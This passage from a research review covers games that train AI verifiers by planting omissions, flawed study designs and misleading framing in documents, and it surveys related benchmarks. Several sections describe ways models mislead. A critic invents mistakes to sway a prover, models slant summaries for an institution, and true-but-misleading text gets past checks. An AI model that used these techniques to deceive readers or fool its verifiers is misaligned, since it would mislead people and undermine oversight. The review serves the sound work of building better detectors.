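Their pipeline has four stages. First, a model extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. The second stage drops unsupported or duplicated facts and grades the rest by severity. The third checks whether each fact is in the note. Finally, a simple rule flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

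The other method does all this in one prompt. The automatic optimiser had already written a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. That prompt performed badly at first because the judge's reasoning budget was too small to follow it, but it worked with a larger budget.

| | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
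|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Detection rates were higher for critical omissions, at 40% for the pipeline and 59% for the single prompt. The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note, but it identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score. The pipeline is also poor at detecting false statements, because adding one to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. It would need a second verifier to catch them.

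When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version of the pipeline that returned a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79 on the same notes. The researchers attribute about a third of the improvement to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts.

Averaging those verdicts loses most of the benefit. A typical list has about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes the share the note covers. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. In one comparison at the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on coverage detected 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

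That rule depends on the severity grades. If the pipeline flagged missing facts of middle severity as well, it would detect 59% of notes with omissions but also flag 36% of clean notes. Doctors leave many true and relevant facts out of good notes. The verifier has to decide which omissions matter, and the transcript alone is not enough to determine that.

Like the procedure that built the benchmark, the pipeline lists facts from the transcript, and it uses some of the same models, so it may simply be good at recovering its makers' answer key. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts, achieved similar paired discrimination. They also had a physician examine ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judge had reached which verdict. The physician sided with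 the pipeline every time. This result supports the pipeline, but the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

Neither method can reliably detect that a fact has been deleted if it is restated elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about the rate at which it flags clean notes. These omissions can matter even though the information is still in the note, because in 90% of cases the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks under "Examination" for a colleague's findings will not see the Murphy's sign there. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, which they have not yet tried.

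Finally, Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and no error in the other 174. With the benchmark settings, the pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed, because real notes, unlike those with a planted omission, leave out more than one fact. After they reset the single prompt's threshold, it detected 32% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

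So the methods ranked in the same order on planted and natural omissions, but their error rates differed. The pipeline correctly flagged 45 notes, and in 34 of them a flag described the same missing fact that the panel had confirmed, according to a simple comparison of the wording.

### When there is no transcript

A reader of a scientific paper has no transcript to check it against. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The models caught the first set of errors almost at once, and to make the task harder, Litvak had to delete text as well as alter it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs, and another removed the explanation of how the researchers calculated their main measure.

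The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven that none of them caught were all omissions.

In one of the seven, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data) and the researchers' assurance that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted. None of the systems raised the issue.

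Seven out of seven is striking, but it doesn't give a detection rate for omissions, because Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions. The systems evidently caught some deletions. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and systems that commented more generally caught more. Litvak checked only a sample of the planted errors by hand. Litvak suggests giving more weight to categories that systems often miss, but this would not work for errors that every system misses.

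These omissions are also harder to confirm than the clinical ones. Litvak knows that the original paper had a preregistration statement and that the altered one does not. But whether its absence is a flaw depends on what psychologists expect a paper to include, and plenty of sound studies were never preregistered. A reporting checklist that required the statement would settle this. It would probably also help the verifier, who could answer a question like "Does the paper state that it reports all measures?" by looking for that statement in the text.

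### Which omissions a game can represent

An error-injection game can represent an omission when a source outside the work determines what the work should contain. For a clinical note, that source is the transcript. For a psychology paper it could be a reporting checklist, and for the drug-trial report it would be the protocol and the patient data. An omission can then meet all three conditions, though each is harder to meet than for a changed digit.

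To produce the omission, the perturber has to find every trace of the missing fact. Suppose it wants to hide the forty patients who left the drug trial. If it deletes only the sentence about them, the report still states that 300 patients enrolled and 260 completed the trial, so a verifier can find the gap by subtraction. If it also changes 300 to 260, it has planted a false number, which the verifier can catch by checking the protocol. If it deletes the enrolment figure instead, it has made a larger omission, which the verifier could catch with most reporting checklists. Hiding the patients well takes several coordinated edits, which the one-step limit in SPC and APRM would not allow.

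Confirming the omission means checking that the fact is really gone and that its absence matters. A panel of models can do the first check fairly well. The second requires a written standard, as the weak agreement between graders without a rubric shows.

Scoring is the easiest condition to meet. The verifier can name the missing fact, since there is no sentence to quote, and the game can compare that answer with the key. The main risk is that the starting document already lacked other facts, which would leave the key incomplete.

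This covers only omissions that the source or checklist reveals. Suppose the drug can damage the kidneys, but nobody in the trial tested kidney function. The patient data contain no kidney results, so a verifier that lists the facts in the data and looks for each one in the report will find them all. It will catch the missing tests only if it has a checklist that includes kidney function.

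## Planting flawed designs and unsupported conclusions

A perturber that plants a flawed design has to change everything in the document that depends on the design, or the leftover contradictions will reveal the flaw.

### Four ways to plant the wrong comparison group

Suppose that 150 patients in the drug trial took the drug and 150 took a placebo. Blood pressure fell by 10 points in the treated group and by 7 points in the placebo group, so the drug's effect is 3 points. The perturber wants the report to compare the treated patients with people who declined to join. It can carry the change through the report to different depths:

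1. It changes one sentence. The methods section now describes a comparison group of 150 people who declined to join. The next paragraph still explains how the trial assigned patients at random, and the results table still has a column headed "Placebo". A verifier can point to the mismatch without knowing anything about trials.
2. It replaces every mention of the placebo group. Now the people who refused to join are taking dummy tablets and reporting headaches to the trial nurse.
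3. It rewrites all the text. The random assignment and the dummy tablets disappear, and the decliners' readings now come from clinic records. The words agree with one another, but the numbers still come from the placebo group. The two groups are suspiciously alike in age, weight and earlier illnesses, and the main result, 3 points, is still correct.
4. It redoes the analysis. The perturber obtains the decliners' real records, in which blood pressure fell by only 2 points, and writes a new report from the output. The drug now appears to lower blood pressure by 8 points, and nothing in the report contradicts anything else.

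Only the fourth report resembles what an agent with a bad plan would write. Such an agent chooses the wrong comparison group early and bases the rest of the report on the results, so the report contains no trace of a better design. To catch the flaw, a verifier has to know that people who decline a trial may differ from people who join one.

The contradictions in the shallower versions are an inconsistency cue, a sign of tampering that remains only because the perturber did not revise the rest of the report to match the change. This cue is worth learning, since careless work often contradicts itself. But a verifier could become very good at spotting contradictions and still accept the fourth report.

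The fourth version is also hard to produce. The decliners' records may not exist, and if the perturber invents them, it has planted fabricated data as well as a bad design. The finished report differs greatly from the original, so neither SPC's one-step rule nor APRM's limits on how much a text may change would allow it.

Unsupported conclusions are easier to plant because the flaw is the mismatch between the conclusion and the results. If the trial measured only blood pressure and the edited report concludes that the drug prevents strokes, the perturber should leave the results unchanged, because a natural overclaim would have the same mismatch.

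### How far existing benchmarks carry a change

Researchers who plant flaws in scientific papers mostly edit the text and leave the experiments unchanged. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, made relatively shallow edits, altering single statements by find-and-replace and keeping the contradicting evidence so that every error would be detectable. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) at three levels of severity.

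In two other benchmarks, the changes extend to more of the paper. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had a model alter a finding, a conclusion or a result, then edit the related passages. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, let a model change as many passages as it needed to undermine one of a paper's main claims.

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces LimitGen, which is built from papers on language processing and is the closest thing to a collection of planted design flaws. For each paper, experts chose suitable weaknesses and identified the sections they would affect, and GPT-4o edited those sections.

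| Benchmark | Planted flaws | How far the change goes | Best result by an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 in 55 papers | One statement, with contradicting evidence kept | 25% detected |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 papers | Usually one passage | 71% detected in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| Dycke and Gurevych | 391 in 133 papers | Connected passages, 2.6 edits on average | No significant effect on reviews |
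| Xi and colleagues | 713 | As many passages as the error needs | 39% detected, with ten guesses |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,000 drawn from 500 papers | All sections that experts consider relevant | 72.5% detected, with three guesses |

The detection rates do not fall steadily as the changes go deeper, but the studies used different models, instructions and scoring rules. None of these five studies planted the same flaw in the same paper at several depths, which would be necessary to measure how much verifiers depend on the inconsistency cue.

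### Contradictions that verifiers miss

One of Alharbi's examples is a serious design flaw. The original sentence, "we train on distinct splits with no overlap", means that the researchers tested their model on data it had not seen in training. The altered sentence is "we train and evaluate on the same split", which would let a model score well by memorising the answers. The set-up section still describes separate data, so this is the first of the four versions above.

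Two open models of an earlier generation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the altered papers. With an ordinary review prompt, they detected 12.1% of the errors. They detected 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the abstract's numbers with the tables and the claims about figures with the images. They still missed most errors, even though the added instruction directed them to the inconsistency cue. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy "degrades with depth" beside tables that show it improving.

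Newer models do much better. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three of them a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 63.9% in machine-learning papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 12% and 11%. Detailed instructions helped most systems. With them, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, improved from 29% to 61% on astrophysics because it wrote scripts to check the numbers. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with code, computer algebra and a search for the cited papers, caught 71% on astrophysics and 77% on machine learning.

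These results are impressive for contradictions, which are most of what the severity scale measures. For general issues, the scale runs from a typo, through a mismatch between methods and results or a mention of nonexistent evidence, to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because these generally lack a clear right answer. The wrong comparison group in the drug trial is such a problem, so the 81% detection rate does not apply to it.

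They also ran every system on unaltered copies. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, and the adjudicators, which were mostly AI models, judged 2.8% of them clearly false. That figure is a share of complaints, whereas a false-alarm rate is usually a share of sound passages. The adjudicators either confirmed the other complaints or found them too ambiguous to settle, so published papers, like clinicians' notes, are an imperfect starting point for a perturber.

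### Changing what a paper concludes

Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper's argument as having four levels: a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding. The paper is sound only if every link holds. Their benchmark deliberately excludes flawed designs. It alters the results, conclusions and finding but not the method, because judging a method takes background knowledge, while a reader can check the other links mostly from the paper itself.

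GPT-4o-mini made three kinds of change:

- It altered a finding, by presenting a correlation as a cause, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition on which the finding depends.
- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion. In one paper, a 5% improvement in accuracy gained "an even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment had produced.
- It weakened a result that a conclusion relied on, for instance by lowering a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

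The edits had to be minimal, much as in APRM, so a preference for small changes is again part of the design.

Dycke and Gurevych compared each AI review of an altered paper with the same system's review of the original, without asking the reviewers to look for errors. They measured the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive remarks, and the overall score. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. No reviewer reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless edits. To check that their measures could detect a reaction, they wrote artificial reviews that mentioned the planted flaw and gave a lower score, and these did differ significantly.

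An average can miss some detections, since a review that mentions the planted flaw among ten other complaints may look no harsher than before. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) retested the idea more directly on 115 papers from the same collection, counting an error as detected if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

Their system, also called ProReviewer, is an 8-billion-parameter model that decides which section to read next and keeps a log of the paper's claims. It marks each claim as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and updates the log as it reads. The table compares it with three systems that use a 397-billion-parameter model.

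| System | Altered findings | Altered results | Altered conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |

The three larger systems did worst on altered findings. A likely reason is that a changed result or an invented 7% contradicts another number, whereas turning a correlation into a cause may change only a verb, so the reviewer has to consider what the evidence can support. ProReviewer did better on altered findings but still missed about three quarters of them. Sometimes it overlooked numerical contradictions or reasoned wrongly about cause and effect. In other cases it recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review, so a score based on the final review underestimates what the system detected.

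### Errors that break a claim

Xi and colleagues have a model read a machine-learning paper, list its main claims, and plant an error that undermines one of them, without using a fixed list of error types. The error must be conceptual, fit the surrounding text, and be detectable from the paper alone. The model may edit several passages to keep the paper coherent. A second step lists other passages that the error affects, because changing an algorithm's goal, for example, may also make a later statement about its running time wrong.

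The researchers then discard errors that are too easy. In one of several filters, a fresh copy of the model that planted the error searches the altered paper, and the researchers keep the error only if the copy misses it. GPT 5 produced 9,154 errors, of which 5% passed all the steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025, of which 32% passed.

Five models then searched for the errors, each returning up to ten passages ranked by importance. GPT 5 did best, with its first choice right 9% of the time and at least one of its choices right 39% of the time. The errors were selected because a model had missed them, so these figures probably underestimate how often GPT 5 would catch an ordinary planted error. Which errors were selected also depends on chance. GPT 5 found 31% of the errors that it had planted and another copy of it had missed, although more lenient scoring explains part of this.

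Annotators examined 118 of the planted errors and found no surface contradictions, which is good evidence that a capable perturber can coordinate several edits. But nobody reran the experiments, so even the most careful of these papers is like the third version of the drug-trial report, in which new text surrounds the old numbers.

The scoring is less suited to design flaws. A verifier gets credit for quoting a passage that contains or reflects the error, whether or not it identifies what is wrong. If a bad comparison group affects half the report, quoting any affected passage earns credit. Alharbi's stricter rule requires a review to identify both where the error is and what it is.

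### Planted weaknesses and the human baseline

The flaws in LimitGen include unsuitable methods, poor data, missing comparisons with rival methods, inappropriate data sets and missing ablation studies (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes). In one example, a paper on parsing sentences uses a restricted type of grammar that a computer can process efficiently. GPT-4o changed the text to describe a more general type, which Xu and colleagues call outdated and unsuitable for the task, but the paper's results still come from the original grammar.

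Some examples also contain inconsistencies that could give the error away. When GPT-4o removed the comparisons with rival methods from a paper on recognising emotions, it left in a claim that the new method "significantly improves" the score by 1.99%, without a baseline. In another version of the same paper, it deleted one of four data sets, but the altered passage still gives the number as four before listing three. Human validators checked all 1,000 examples and revised 112, yet these inconsistencies remained, so they are evidently easy to overlook.

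In the test, a system is told which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its methodology, and lists up to three weaknesses. It succeeds if one of them matches the planted type. Xu and colleagues also had two experts attempt 50 examples. The table shows accuracy as judged by human markers. MARG is a system in which several copies of a small model discuss the paper, and "search" means the system could consult related papers.

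| Reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 82.0% |
| MARG with search | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 61.9% |
| MARG | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% |

Search made a large difference, as expected if the task depends on knowing what good research in a field looks like. Zubeldia and colleagues found something similar for citation errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47% of them, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature was apparently better.

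The two experts' score of 82% is best read as what specialists can do when they know roughly what they are looking for. Both had helped to create or validate the data set, so they knew what sorts of weakness to expect, and they knew that each paper contained a planted one. The journal reviewers in the BMJ trial by Schroter and colleagues had neither advantage, and before training they caught less than a third of the major errors. Xi and colleagues also cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. The models in the table date from 2024, so the gap between them and the experts may have narrowed or closed since.

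### Wrong, or only weaker?

The validity check is clearer for a changed digit than for a changed design, because even experts may disagree about whether a changed design is an error. A paper that tests its method on three data sets instead of four is a little less convincing, but it isn't wrong. Xi and colleagues make this objection to LimitGen, which includes weaknesses such as missing ablation studies and irrelevant citations. Whether such a gap counts as a flaw depends on what a field expects, as with the preregistration statements that Litvak deleted.

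In Dycke and Gurevych's study, three researchers judged whether edits damaged a paper's soundness, and their combined verdict was that 90% did. But on the 25 altered papers used to measure agreement, their agreement score was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They agreed much more often about whether an edit was plausible. One source of disagreement was the word "significant", which one reader may take as a statistical claim and another as ordinary emphasis.

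In *FLAWS*, by contrast, two annotators agreed on whether each of 58 planted errors was valid, and they judged 57 valid. In the larger sample of 118, eight were invalid, mostly because the edit restated an assumption, reworded a simplification, or highlighted a limitation the paper already had. The two studies used different papers and errors, but agreement may have been better in *FLAWS* partly because its annotators answered a narrower question. It is easier to decide whether a flaw breaks a particular claim than whether it makes a whole paper unsound.

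Uncertain labels affect training as well as test scores. If the answer key marks a defensible design as an error, a verifier that correctly accepts the design loses a point. Over many rounds, the verifier may learn to flag any unusual design.

### Flaws that allow a firm label

A label is hardest to dispute when someone can rerun the study with the right design and get a different conclusion. Suppose blood pressure had fallen by 10 points in the placebo group as well. The drug would then have no effect, but the comparison with decliners would still show an 8-point benefit. A rerun with the placebo comparison would overturn that conclusion, so nobody would need to debate whether the original design was merely weak.

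In the original example, the estimated reduction in blood pressure is 3 points compared with placebo and 8 points compared with decliners. The rerun still supports a report that concludes only that the drug lowers blood pressure, but not one that claims a reduction of 8 points. The answer key therefore has to name the claim that the flaw invalidates.

A rerun settles the matter only if there is good reason to trust one design over the other. Here the reason is random assignment, which makes the two groups alike on average. If two statisticians handle missing readings in different but defensible ways and get different answers, the conclusion is fragile, but neither has made an error that a game could score.

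The check also discards bad designs that happen to give the right answer. If the decliners in one trial closely resembled the people who joined, the comparison would come out about right, and the game would treat the flaw as harmless. A reviewer would still be right to object, because the researchers could not have known that the two groups would be so alike. Like the game, SPC treats a faulty step as harmless if it does not affect the final answer. A test on invented patients would expose the bias only if its author built in the differences between decliners and joiners.

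Some flaws can be established without rerunning the study. Testing a model on its own training data cannot show how it handles new data, whatever score it gets. Calling a result significant with a *p*-value of 0.08 is wrong under the usual threshold of 0.05. Pixtral-Large detected this kind of error more often than any other in Alharbi's study, about 70% of the time. If the trial's protocol specifies a placebo comparison, a report that uses decliners as the comparison group departs from it, although someone still has to judge how much that matters.

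AI agents could make reruns easier, because much of their analysis exists as code. A perturber could change the comparison group in the agent's plan, then have the agent repeat the analysis and write a new report, instead of editing a finished one. This would produce the fourth version of the drug-trial report, with no leftover contradictions, and the two sets of results would help confirm the label. The rerun would still require data on the decliners. The two reports would also differ in wording, order and many small choices, so researchers would need several reports from each plan to tell whether a verifier was responding to the design.

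## Planting misleading framing

To plant misleading framing, the perturber leaves the results alone and changes their order, how much space each one gets, and the words that describe them. Unlike a bad design, this framing can't be exposed by rerunning the analysis, because the design and the numbers may both be sound.

### True sentences, false conclusion

The slanted summary of the drug trial opens with the benefit to women over sixty-five. It passes a sentence-by-sentence check because every sentence is true. A lie detector wouldn't help either. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents a way to catch statements that a model believes to be false, but it expressly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

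Psychologists call this kind of deception paltering, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) includes it among the ways language models disregard the truth. In an experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model restricted to true claims still increased people's belief in conspiracy theories, though the restriction weakened its effect. The researchers distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

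A game therefore has to define a framing error by its effect on readers. Take a question that the data can answer, such as how likely the drug is to help a typical patient. Let *b*(*x*) be the average answer of people who have read text *x*. The effect of the framing is

Δ = *b*(slanted version) − *b*(neutral version)

where both versions report the same facts. A large Δ shows that the presentation changed what readers believe, but it doesn't show which version misled them. For that, the game also needs the right answer to the question.

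### Spin in medical research

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. They have studied how common spin is much more often than how it affects readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two that examined the effect on readers.

One of the two was SPIIN, a randomised trial that Isabelle Boutron and others reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took 30 published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote each one without the spin. 150 clinicians each read an original abstract, another 150 each read a rewritten one, and all 300 rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

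Clinicians gave the treatment an average rating of 3.6 when the abstract contained spin and 2.9 when it didn't, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Clinicians who read the version with spin also thought the trial was less rigorous, so they may have noticed that something was wrong even though they rated the treatment more highly.

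SPIIN came close to changing only the framing, but the rewritten abstracts also differed in other ways. In one pair, a new breast-cancer treatment did not delay the disease significantly longer than the comparison treatment. The published abstract calls it "as effective as" the other treatment, and the rewritten one calls it "not more effective". The first phrase is arguably an overclaim, since failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. The rewritten abstract also adds the number of deaths and the time until treatment failed, and drops some favourable figures. So the 0.71 points combine the effects of framing, omissions and unsupported conclusions.

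The same is true of a later experiment with larger effects. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues gave 900 people, nearly all of them patients, news stories with or without spin. Readers of the stories with spin rated the chance of benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher, depending on the type of study in the story. But the neutral stories also included extra warnings, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients.

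These results are averages over many texts, but a validity check requires a verdict on each one, which would take a lot of readers for each entry in the answer key. In SPIIN, only about five clinicians read each version of each abstract. Judging by how much their ratings varied, a study would need roughly 250 clinicians per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.71-point effect in a single abstract. For the 2.3-point effect in news stories, about 20 readers per version would be enough.

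### Language models as readers

Language models would be much cheaper readers than clinicians, but spin affects them differently. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 models and asked each the same questions the clinicians had answered. The models included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, as well as several specialised in medicine.

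| Readers | Effect of spin on perceived benefit (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.71 |
| Language models, average | 3.38 |
| Models told which abstracts had spin | 1.94 |
| Models asked to look for spin first, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97%. Yet even models that were right more than 80% of the time gave much higher ratings to the abstracts with spin. In oversight, a verifier could therefore score well at detecting planted spin and still be misled when its task is to judge the treatment.

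Spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. Models that read only the summaries still rated the treatments more highly when the original abstract had spin. A verifier that reads only another model's summary could therefore be misled by spin in the original document.

The gap of 3.38 points may partly reflect how bluntly the neutral versions are worded. A treatment that is "not more effective" than another may still help patients, so a low rating is not necessarily correct. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. In a second test, on 150 abstracts from other branches of medicine, GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions and the average gap was 1.99 points. There were no human ratings for comparison.

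Still, if a game used models like these to confirm framing errors, it would probably count as misleading some texts that hardly affect a clinician. A perturber rewarded for changing the models' ratings would learn to use framing that sways models but may not sway people.

### A critic that attacks a correct solution

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the Critic-Discernment Game, which avoids the need to survey readers. A model called the prover solves a maths problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic argues that the solution contains an invented mistake. The prover is not told which critic it faces and has to either keep or revise its solution.

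| First answer | Critic | Final answer | Prover's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Misleading | Right | 1 + η | 0 |
| Right | Misleading | Wrong | η | 1 |
| Wrong | Helpful | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Helpful | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus η makes it worth more to solve the problem at the first attempt and resist the critic than to correct a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues keep a misleading critique for training only if it changes the prover's answer in more than 75% of attempts.

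This is closer to framing than a changed step is, because the solution stays correct and the critique misleads the reader about it. (Ulusan and colleagues did the reverse when they had a model add persuasive comments that made wrong proofs look sound.) The critic's reward depends on whether the reader changes its answer, but the label is still firm. The program has the right answer and can check whether the critique made the prover's answer worse, so no panel has to decide whether the critique was misleading.

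However, the critic is allowed to make false claims. Its invented mistake is one, and a careful reader can check and reject it. A stricter version of the game could require every remark to be true. In the problem about sharing 12 boxes of 24 pencils among 8 classes, the critic might observe that the solution never mentions whether anyone may open the boxes. This true remark might lead the prover to change its answer from 36 pencils per class to 24, giving each class one sealed box. The program would still mark 24 as wrong.

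Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two rounds. Its accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and from 49.4% to 51.7% on the harder MATH500. They also tested whether it could spot natural errors in solutions to problems that it usually got right. On an even mix of right and wrong steps, the share it judged correctly rose from 55.4% to 67.5% for MATH500 and from 64.4% to 69.3% for GSM8K.

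Training with only the helpful critic produced most of the improvement in finding errors. On MATH500, the model's F1 score was 64.4% before training, 68.9% after training with the helpful critic alone and 71.4% after training with both. The misleading critic mattered more when the model rechecked its own answers. Rechecking did more good than harm on both problem sets after training with both critics, but more harm than good after training with either one alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that a prover trained with only one critic learns either to trust every objection or to ignore them all.

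### Slant with the facts held fixed

A perturber needs little prompting to produce misleading framing. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *JANUS* in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario has three facts for and three against. A model summarises the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once as an employee of an institution that wants, for example, more people to take part. The second instruction does not ask the model to mislead.

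In tests of 12 model configurations, the summaries kept about 99% of the facts under both instructions, so a check for missing facts would have found almost nothing. The institutional instruction changed the order and wording instead. Of the nine possible pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable fact, about one more had the favourable fact first. Every model's wording also shifted in the institution's favour. For instance, a cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently more neutral.

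This method meets the first condition for a representable error. It produces slanted text with a matching neutral version and a complete list of the facts, and it separates framing from omission better than the medical studies do. But the scores measure only the text, not what readers conclude from it. Putting a benefit first is not an error in itself, since a summary has to begin with something. Before using these pairs as an answer key, researchers would still have to show that readers of the slanted version make worse decisions.

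### A verifier trained on the gap between impressions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, trained a verifier on labels derived from simulated readers' impressions. Their data set contains 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. A model writes down its interpretation of the preview alone, then its interpretation of the full article. If the two differ substantially, the preview counts as misleading. Li and colleagues kept only previews on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed, and people who checked the test set confirmed more than 94% of the labels.

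The errors occur naturally, since the previews come from published news. In 67% of the misleading previews, the main problem was missing background or conditions, so the data set covers omission as much as emphasis.

The verifier, OMGuard, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to compare the two impressions, explain the difference and give a verdict. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published figures.

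| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning | 76% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on verdicts only | 75% | 7% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

Reasoning helped the small model find more misleading previews but also made it wrongly flag many sound ones. For the large model, reasoning added false alarms without improving detection. Training clearly helped. OMGuard caught 13 percentage points more of the misleading previews than the version trained only on verdicts, but it also wrongly flagged 9 points more of the sound ones, so overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 86%.

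These rates apply to clear cases, because the filter removed every preview on which the two labelling models disagreed. Borderline cases would probably produce more mistakes of both kinds.

### Without a neutral version

OMGuard also has the full article to compare with the preview. A verifier that is given only one text has a harder task, because emphasis can be legitimate. If the trial's protocol had named women over sixty-five as the main group of interest, the drug report would be right to open with them. Whether the summary is sound or slanted can therefore depend on the protocol, which the verifier may not have.

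Specialists also have trouble making this distinction. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that estimates of how common spin is vary partly because it is hard to tell a balanced account from an attempt to mislead. The instructions for rewriting the SPIIN abstracts include the step "Delete linguistic spin", but the blog Absolutely Maybe notes that they do not explain how.

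*RCMN* (2026) reports experiments in which models given only a claim and its context could often predict how readers would interpret a message. The models were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when the answer depended on something outside it. Detectors of misleading news, such as the one in *Latent Causal Void* (2026), often get that outside information by comparing an article with related coverage.

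A verifier of the drug-trial report could make a similar comparison by reading the summary first and writing down whether a typical patient should take the drug. If the verifier reaches a different answer after reading the full report, the summary is suspect. This won't work if the whole report has the same slant, in which case the verifier needs the protocol and the patient data.

Training only on slanted texts would teach the verifier to object to any strong emphasis, so the game would also need sound texts with equally strong emphasis, such as a summary that opens with older women because the protocol singled them out. The verifier should have to name the false conclusion a reader would draw and propose a small change that would prevent it. The game could then test the change on new readers.

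In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues had models rewrite misleading headlines, adding at most three words, and checked whether the false impression disappeared. The models succeeded in most cases when given a correct explanation of what was misleading, but in just 17% when told only that the headline was misleading.

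## Planting errors spread over a long trajectory

Suppose an agent estimates the cost of a new hospital wing in twenty steps. Each step multiplies the running total by an adjustment for something like wages, delays or the price of steel, and each adjustment is 2% too high. A verifier that tolerates a 5% error per step passes all twenty. But 1.02<sup>20</sup> is about 1.49, so the agent estimates £14.9 million for a wing that should cost £10 million.

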